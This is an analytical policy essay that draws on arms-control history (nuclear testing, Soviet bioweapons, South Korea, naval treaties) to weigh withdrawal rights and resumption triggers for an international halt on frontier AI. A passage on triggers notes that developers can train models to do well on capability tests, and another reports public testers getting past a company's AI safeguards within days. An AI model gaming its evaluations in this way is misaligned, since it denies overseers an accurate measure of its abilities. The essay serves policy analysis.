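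The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States could already threaten any enemy with nuclear destruction. Biological weapons were also fairly cheap, so the United States benefited if poorer countries never came to want them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its programme anyway. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders may have doubted that the Americans had stopped. American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports that a secret programme continued after Nixon renounced biological weapons, and Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time these reports reached them. The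 timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the expansion, but it suggests that a state gains little from holding back if its rival can't confirm that it has.

The programme came to light slowly. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes Soviet documents in which the country's leaders debated how to keep up the deception while they rebuffed American and British protests. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.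 Even then, most of the scientists who talked had worked in its civilian part, and their managers had lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership had ordered the programme.

The United States probably had several reasons not to resume its offensive programme. Germ weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, though vaccines might have, and the nuclear deterrent was unaffected. Resuming would also have broken a treaty that the United States wanted others to keep. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union was weakening, so Washington could hope to get the Soviet programme closed by pressing Moscow. The decision not to resume is harder to explain after the accusation of 1984, when the Soviet Union was still strong and Reagan was expanding most of the American armed forces. His administration spent more on biological defence but did not restart the offensive programme.

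### South Korea since 2006

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. South Korea knew about every test, because seismometers detect them, but it has not built a weapon of its own in the 20 years since the first test.

One reason South Korea has not built nuclear weapons is that the United States has promised to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and keeps about 28,500 troops there. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the two countries agreed to consult more closely on how the United States might use those weapons, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This seems to have reassured the South Korean public for about a year. Support for a South Korean bomb fell from 69.6% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2023, according to surveys reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear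 armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), but rose to 71.4% in 2024.

Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would also hurt South Korea's economy. A member can withdraw on three months' notice, but South Korea gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors that run on imported uranium, and its suppliers would probably stop selling to it. American law requires sanctions on most countries that test a bomb after promising not to have one, and South Korea depends heavily on exports. In the 1970s, similar pressure from the United States made it abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme.

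South Korea could build a nuclear bomb. It has experienced nuclear engineers, missiles that could carry a warhead, and a large stock of spent reactor fuel that contains plutonium. It has no plant to extract the plutonium or to enrich uranium on a large scale, and estimates of how long it would need to build a bomb range from several months to several years. Some South Koreans want to shorten that time without building a weapon, an approach known as nuclear latency. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, lists three main proposals for stronger deterrence: nuclear latency, a South Korean bomb, and the return of American nuclear weapons. States that halted frontier AI but kept their chips and research teams ready would be doing something similar to nuclear latency.

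Recent polls all show majority support for a bomb. The table draws on the Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026), the latest survey in the series that Korea JoongAng Daily reported, and a Gallup Korea poll in The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026):

| Poll | What people were asked to support | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Asan, February 2026 | South Korean nuclear weapons | 80% |
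| Asan, February 2026 | The same, even with international sanctions | 63% |
| Asan, February 2026 | The same, even if American troops left | 52% |
| East Asia Institute, July 2026 | South Korean nuclear weapons if the North's threat persists | 69% |
| Gallup Korea, August 2026 | South Korean nuclear weapons | 65% |

Support can drop much further when people consider the consequences. In a 2023 survey described in The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*, it fell from 60% to about 36–37% after pollsters presented six possible consequences, including sanctions and the end of the American alliance. Trust in the United States doesn't explain opinion well either. In the Asan poll, the share of South Koreans who believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them rose by ten points to 59%, but support for a South Korean bomb also rose.

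The people closest to the decision are more cautious. When CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed South Korean officials, legislators, academics and executives in early 2024, 34% favoured nuclear weapons, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*. In a CSIS survey that closed in October 2025, 75% were opposed or unsure, as Dang reports in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). The 2025 survey also suggests that support in South Korea could rise rapidly if Japan built a bomb first, perhaps by more than if the United States withdrew some of its troops. For a halt in AI, this would mean that one member's departure could do more damage than steady progress by an outsider.

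### Conditions for lasting restraint

| | Nuclear testing | Biological weapons | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the weapon thought decisive? | Not the tests themselves, though they might improve a decisive weapon | No | Yes |
| Did another deterrent exist? | Yes, the American nuclear stockpile | Yes, the American nuclear stockpile | Yes, the American guarantee |
| Was the rival's advance visible? | The tests were, but not the preparations | Only in part until 1989 | Yes |
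| How fast could the state reverse its restraint? | Two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere | Probably years | Months to several years |
| What happened? | Restraint ended after 34 months | It has lasted since 1969 | It has lasted since 2006 |

In all three cases, the state that held back had another deterrent to rely on. Having one may be necessary for lasting restraint, but the end of the moratorium shows that it isn't enough. A visible advance by the rival doesn't always end restraint. North Korea's tests were as visible as the Soviet ones, but South Korea didn't respond with tests of its own.

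The results best fit how quickly each state could reverse its restraint, since the restraint that was easiest to undo was the one that failed. Being ready to resume can make a halt safer by shortening the response time, but it also gives a government under pressure something it can do at once. Three cases are too few to establish this explanation, and the penalties for resuming may matter more. In 1961 nobody could punish the United States for resuming nuclear tests, especially after the Soviet Union had done so first. South Korea would risk its fuel supply, its trade and perhaps its main ally if it resumed.

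An American halt in frontier AI would be much like the test moratorium. If China did not join, no treaty partner would be likely to penalise the United States for resuming, and American companies would press it to resume. The United States could see the models China published, but might not see its preparations for the next one. Catching up would also be harder than in 1962, since a lab that had halted for a year might need about another year to draw level.

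People disagree about whether AI is decisive. Some American officials treat it like the atomic bomb, saying that nothing else would matter if China won. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it, more like a germ that infects its user. The best precedent for their claim that a state needn't copy a rival's weapon is the American response to the Soviet germ programme. But American officials had long studied biological weapons and mostly agreed that they had little military value, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence and governments disagree about what it would do.

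American nuclear weapons would still discourage China from attacking the United States during a halt, as they discouraged the Soviet Union. They would not stop China from building better AI, and they might become a weaker deterrent if that AI could find American submarines. South Korea, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, is an even less useful precedent for the leading state. An ally that gave up frontier AI could perhaps rely on American systems for protection, but the United States would have no stronger ally to rely on if it halted.

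The most serious difference between South Korea's case and frontier AI is the effect of waiting. A country that builds a nuclear deterrent ten years after its rival can still have an effective one, because it needs only enough weapons to threaten unacceptable damage in retaliation. South Korea can therefore keep putting off the decision without losing the option. If AI speeds up its own development, a state that waits may fall too far behind its rival to catch up.

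Restraint in AI would also be more expensive. No company lost customers because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons or producing anthrax, but a country that froze its AI models would lose sales and some economic growth to competitors abroad. The South Korean government has resisted public demand for nuclear weapons for 20 years, partly because building them would hurt the economy. In an AI halt, the economic argument would instead favor resuming development.

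## Withdrawal rights and agreed triggers for resuming development

A halt would cost its members sales and growth every year, so governments would want to know before signing how they could leave. If members can leave, more states will be willing to join, and members can respond if an outsider pulls ahead. But companies and armed forces will then have a reason to prepare for development to resume, and members who see each other preparing may doubt that the halt will last.

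*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual argument for letting states leave a treaty. A withdrawal clause insures a member in case others leave or circumstances change, and a long notice period makes it harder for a member to leave suddenly and take advantage of the rest. These two benefits conflict when only some states halt, because a notice period long enough to protect members from each other also delays their response to a state outside the treaty.

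### Leaving a treaty that has no exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law, sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under the articles that Finke quotes, a state may leave if the treaty provides for it or if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on leaving, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

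A state can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks an outsider could plausibly create such a change by gaining a realistic chance of building better AI than the members. That seems doubtful in a partial halt, because the parties would have foreseen that the outsider might catch up. Courts are also reluctant to accept the argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it when Hungary wanted to abandon a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. Halting states that want the right to resume should therefore write it into the agreement.

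### Two exits compared

Finke's proposal of July 2026 and MIRI's draft treaty both let a member withdraw because of "extraordinary events", a phrase common in arms control. They differ on almost everything else:

| | Finke | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| AI chips on leaving | The state keeps them | The state gives up or disables every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
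| After leaving | The state can train frontier AI again | Members may sabotage or attack its projects if it works towards superintelligence |
| Response to an outsider's advance | Leave and stay ahead | Stop the outsider |

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement. A state outside it, which was far behind them, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. Members must be free to resume in time to stay ahead, so he sets the notice at four months, the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a frontier data centre. By Finke's account, about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit* had longer notice periods.

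A four-month notice period lets a member keep up with an outsider only if the member gives notice at once. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and each side has 100,000 H100s, so a training run that reaches the limit takes about five months. The outsider finishes its data centre in month four and its model in month nine. A member that gave notice on the day construction began could start training in month four, in a data centre it already had, and finish at the same time as the outsider. If it took two months to detect the site and one more to decide, it would finish three months after the outsider. With a 12-month notice period, it would finish at least eight months after the outsider, even if it had kept its chips.

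Finke's reasoning doesn't fit a halt that China hasn't joined, because China already has large data centres. Members facing China would want to be able to resume almost immediately. A notice period that short would give them little protection against each other.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would prevent a state from leaving in order to catch up with a rival. A departing state would have to spend its notice year helping the other members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so most ordinary AI services running on its territory would stop too. A state that left because an outsider was ahead would then be unable to overtake it, and would be worse off than if it had never joined, at least if the outsider still had its own chips.

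Scher and colleagues chose these terms because they fear that if one country left, others would follow it into a race. The terms fit their view that members should stop an outsider rather than compete with it. But a president who believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence would be more likely to break the treaty openly than to spend a year dismantling his own country's data centres under foreign supervision. The clause would probably be better at deterring a member tempted by a small advantage than one that thought its survival was at stake.

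Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if every state with a realistic chance of building frontier AI had signed. Instead, members would wait for a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If they couldn't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

### How states have left other treaties

Notice periods in past treaties range from three months to two years:

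| Treaty | Notice required | How a member left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and announced its withdrawal in January 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
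| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after a first period of three years | The United States left in November 2020 and rejoined 107 days later |

The Washington treaty limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and allowed Japan three tons for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Japan's ambassador explained its objection to this ratio in a note that the US Office of the Historian has published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Article XXIII, in an official print at the National Library of New Zealand, let any party end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. When Japan gave notice, the other powers were therefore warned and would be free to build at the same moment as Japan. But Japanese naval architects used those two years to design the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and shipbuilders laid its keel in November 1937.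 An AI company could similarly use a notice period to design its next model and collect the data, even if it had to wait to start the training run.

The closest precedent for leaving an agreement because of outsiders is the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Announcing the withdrawal, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered the country's ability to protect itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke quotes him. He didn't accuse Russia of cheating. The United States and Russia still signed a new treaty on nuclear weapons in May 2002, but the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. If a member of an AI halt resumed development because of an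 outsider, it could lose the cooperation of other members in the same way.

North Korea showed how a state can use up a notice period in advance. It suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many governments never accepted this claim, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could close the loophole by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave.

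A long notice period can also give voters time to change their minds. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the treaty's waiting periods delayed the departure until the day after the 2020 election. Joe Biden won and quickly rejoined the agreement. Trump took the country out again in his second term, so the delay had only a temporary effect. A notice period could still help in a halt if the pressure to leave came from a brief panic over a rival's new model.

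### The escalator clauses

The naval treaties of the 1930s gave members a milder remedy than leaving. The London treaty of 1930 limited the smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy had not accepted those limits. The treaty's "escalator clause", Article 21 in the National Library of New Zealand's copy, let a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships announce an increase of its own and give its reasons. The others could then make proportionate increases.

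Its successor, the London treaty of 1936, was stricter about procedure. The United States, Britain and France signed it after Japan walked out of the negotiations. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons. If a country outside the treaty authorised or acquired a larger one, members could exceed the limit only as far as their security required. They first had to explain their plans and consult for three months to keep the increase small.

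The 14-inch limit on guns had a simpler trigger. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose without anyone having to prove what Japan was building.

The limit on tonnage did depend on what Japan was building, and nobody outside Japan could be sure what that was. Time reported that in early 1938 the three treaty powers heard Japan had begun building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. Japan wouldn't tell them. American officials wanted to use the escalator clause, but conceded in a telegram on 8 March that they had "no completely convincing evidence" for doing so (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). French diplomats could not confirm the reports either, and warned of what might follow once one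 power departed from the limits (Office of the Historian).

To get around the missing evidence, the Americans argued in draft wording published by the Office of the Historian that Japan's refusal to give information left the treaty powers no choice but to accept the reports. They invoked the clause at the end of March. According to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, Japanese naval circles replied that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, and that a weaker navy needed secrecy. The United States had earlier wanted no upper limit, but on 30 June 1938 the three powers signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

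Japan had exceeded the old limit, as reported, but by more than the reports estimated. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons. The clause let the three powers respond together within a few months and keep a limit on themselves, but it did not give them ships any sooner. The first American battleship of the new size, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, 14 months after the *Yamato*.

Halting states could adopt the American rule and assume the worst when an outsider refuses to answer questions about its AI. But an outsider that is behind in AI has the same reason for secrecy that Japan had. If China refused all inspections from the start, the condition for resuming development would be met on the first day of the halt.

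### What could count as a trigger

A resumption trigger is a condition agreed in advance under which halting states may restart development. Much of the writing on AI agreements asks when development would be safe again. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have solved problems of controlling AI successfully for years, misuse controls are strong, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. An outsider could force the question much earlier, so a partial halt would also need triggers that concern the outsider:

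| Trigger | How well members can verify it | Risk of a false alarm | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's compute passes a set amount | Only roughly | High, since the chips may be serving customers | The outsider hides chips, or officials who want to resume inflate the estimate |
| The outsider's AI passes agreed tests | Well for published models, poorly for secret ones | Moderate, since developers can train a model to do well on tests | The outsider withholds its best model, or companies lobby for easy tests |
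| A fixed date arrives | Perfectly | High, since the date has nothing to do with the danger | Companies prepare for the date and lobby against renewal |
| Members vote to resume | Perfectly | Depends on the evidence they see | States trade votes or use a veto to win concessions |

A compute trigger is hard to set. Estimates of China's chips at the end of 2025 range from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so members could not have agreed whether China had passed a trigger of 2 million. The trigger would also become outdated as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same level of danger with about 670,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 220,000 after two, which is less than even the low estimate of what China already had.

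A test of the outsider's models is closer to what members care about, but members would have to choose how capable a model must be to justify resuming. China would probably match the frozen American models within seven to 14 months. If that were the trigger, the halt would end then, whether or not superintelligence was near. Members could instead wait for an AI that could do most AI research by itself. But the outsider would have a strong reason to hide such an AI, and by the time members saw it, it might be too late to catch up.

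Requiring several kinds of evidence would reduce false alarms. Members could track five independent indicators, such as chip purchases, power use, published models, intercepted messages and defectors' reports. If each had a 10% chance a year of giving a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, resuming only when at least three showed danger would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.9% a year and raise the chance of detecting a real danger to 94%. Over 20 years without any danger, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 16%, compared with 88% for a single indicator.

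These invented figures are too favourable because they were calculated as if the indicators were independent. In 2002, American analysts had several kinds of evidence about Iraq, but they interpreted all of it using the same assumption. A secretive outsider could also hide most of the indicators at once. The rule would still be better than relying on one source, especially if a different agency or country judged each kind of evidence.

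A date is the easiest trigger to administer. Finke recommends setting one mainly to give members time to agree on better conditions. He warns that if developers expect the agreement to lapse, they will use its final period to prepare to resume development. Members might then need stricter rules towards the end.

Voting lets states take new evidence into account, but the result depends heavily on who votes. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the training limits were relaxed, so either could keep the halt in force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states. If the treaty's own agency proposed a higher limit, a majority of the members present could approve it, and because ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough. This makes it easier to respond to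 a rival outside the treaty, but it also means six states could loosen the limit against the wishes of the United States and China.

Safety triggers can fail too. Finke describes an AI company that paid people to attack its safeguards. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members that had agreed to resume after the first result would have done so too early. Finke also considers requiring a period without AI accidents, but points out that anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident.

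### A pledge that depended on competitors

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The policy mentioned an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition had thus become an ordinary reason not to pause, rather than an emergency exception. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a large enough lead to pause under the new rule.

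Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge supports the view that restraint is hard to keep while rivals advance, but a company's policy is much easier to change than a treaty. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's consent or have to give any other party notice. Later in 2026, it also delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, so it was still willing to hold back for short periods after dropping the pledge.

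### Responding in steps

Halting states could also respond to an outsider without resuming fully. They might first tighten security and monitoring, then permit a few larger systems for cyber defence. The version of the treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies might suit this, since it lets two-thirds of the council approve supervised exceptions to the training limit. The states could then raise the limit for everyone, but only as far as the outsider's largest known training run. Finke likewise expects members to relax an agreement through gradual increases.

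If members only match the outsider's models, they will always be behind. With three months of consultation and five months of training, they would match each new model eight months after it appeared. If the outsider released a better model every six months, members would be one or two models behind. That lag might be tolerable while the models were ordinary commercial systems, but matching would not help if the next one were a superintelligence. Members' compute limit would also have to be higher than the amount the outsider used, since the outsider's better methods would produce a stronger model from the same compute.

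Even a limited step can endanger the whole agreement. In the 1930s, the British government feared that if Japan's actions led other powers to invoke the escalator clause, this would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. As a precaution, members could let each increase lapse after a year unless they agreed that the outsider still justified it, although companies that had rebuilt their research teams would lobby hard for renewal.

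### Staying ready to resume

A right to resume is worth little to a state that has lost the ability. In 1963, American military leaders worried that this would happen under the treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
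- facilities that would allow a prompt return to testing in the atmosphere
- better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese progress

President Kennedy accepted the conditions in a letter to Senate leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty also allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, which American negotiators had wanted partly because China might test a bomb. China tested one in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and no member withdrew.

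All four safeguards have equivalents in AI. Members could permit some research, pay to keep experienced researchers together, maintain data centres that could return to training, and watch the outsider more closely. Permitting research would be the hardest to reconcile with the limits in MIRI's draft. Without it, keeping researchers together would also be difficult, because good ones might not stay for work that never advanced.

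Readiness makes members more dangerous to each other, since a member that could resume quickly under the rules could also break out quickly in violation of them. Let R be the time a member needs to go from a decision to resume to superintelligence. R has to be short enough to answer the outsider, but long enough for the other members to catch and stop a cheat:

time to catch and stop a cheat < R < outsider's time − time to detect the outsider − time to decide

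In the earlier example, the outsider needed 24 months, and the halting states took six months to detect its attempt and three to decide what to do, so R must be below 15 months. Suppose inspectors would detect a cheating member in one month, and the others would need three months to decide and four to stop it. R must then be above eight months. If the outsider needed only 16 months, R would have to be both below seven months and above eight, so no level of readiness would work.

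Members could escape this conflict if resuming together were much faster than resuming alone. Scher and colleagues mention chips with hardware locks that would need approval from several countries to keep running. They also suggest giving the United States and China switches to permanently shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in other countries, where members could seize them if the owner left the agreement. A group that agreed to resume could then move quickly, while a member that tried to break out alone would lose its chips. But any country whose approval was needed could also block a response to the outsider. Making such locks reliable would take further work, and Finke designed his proposal for a world without them.
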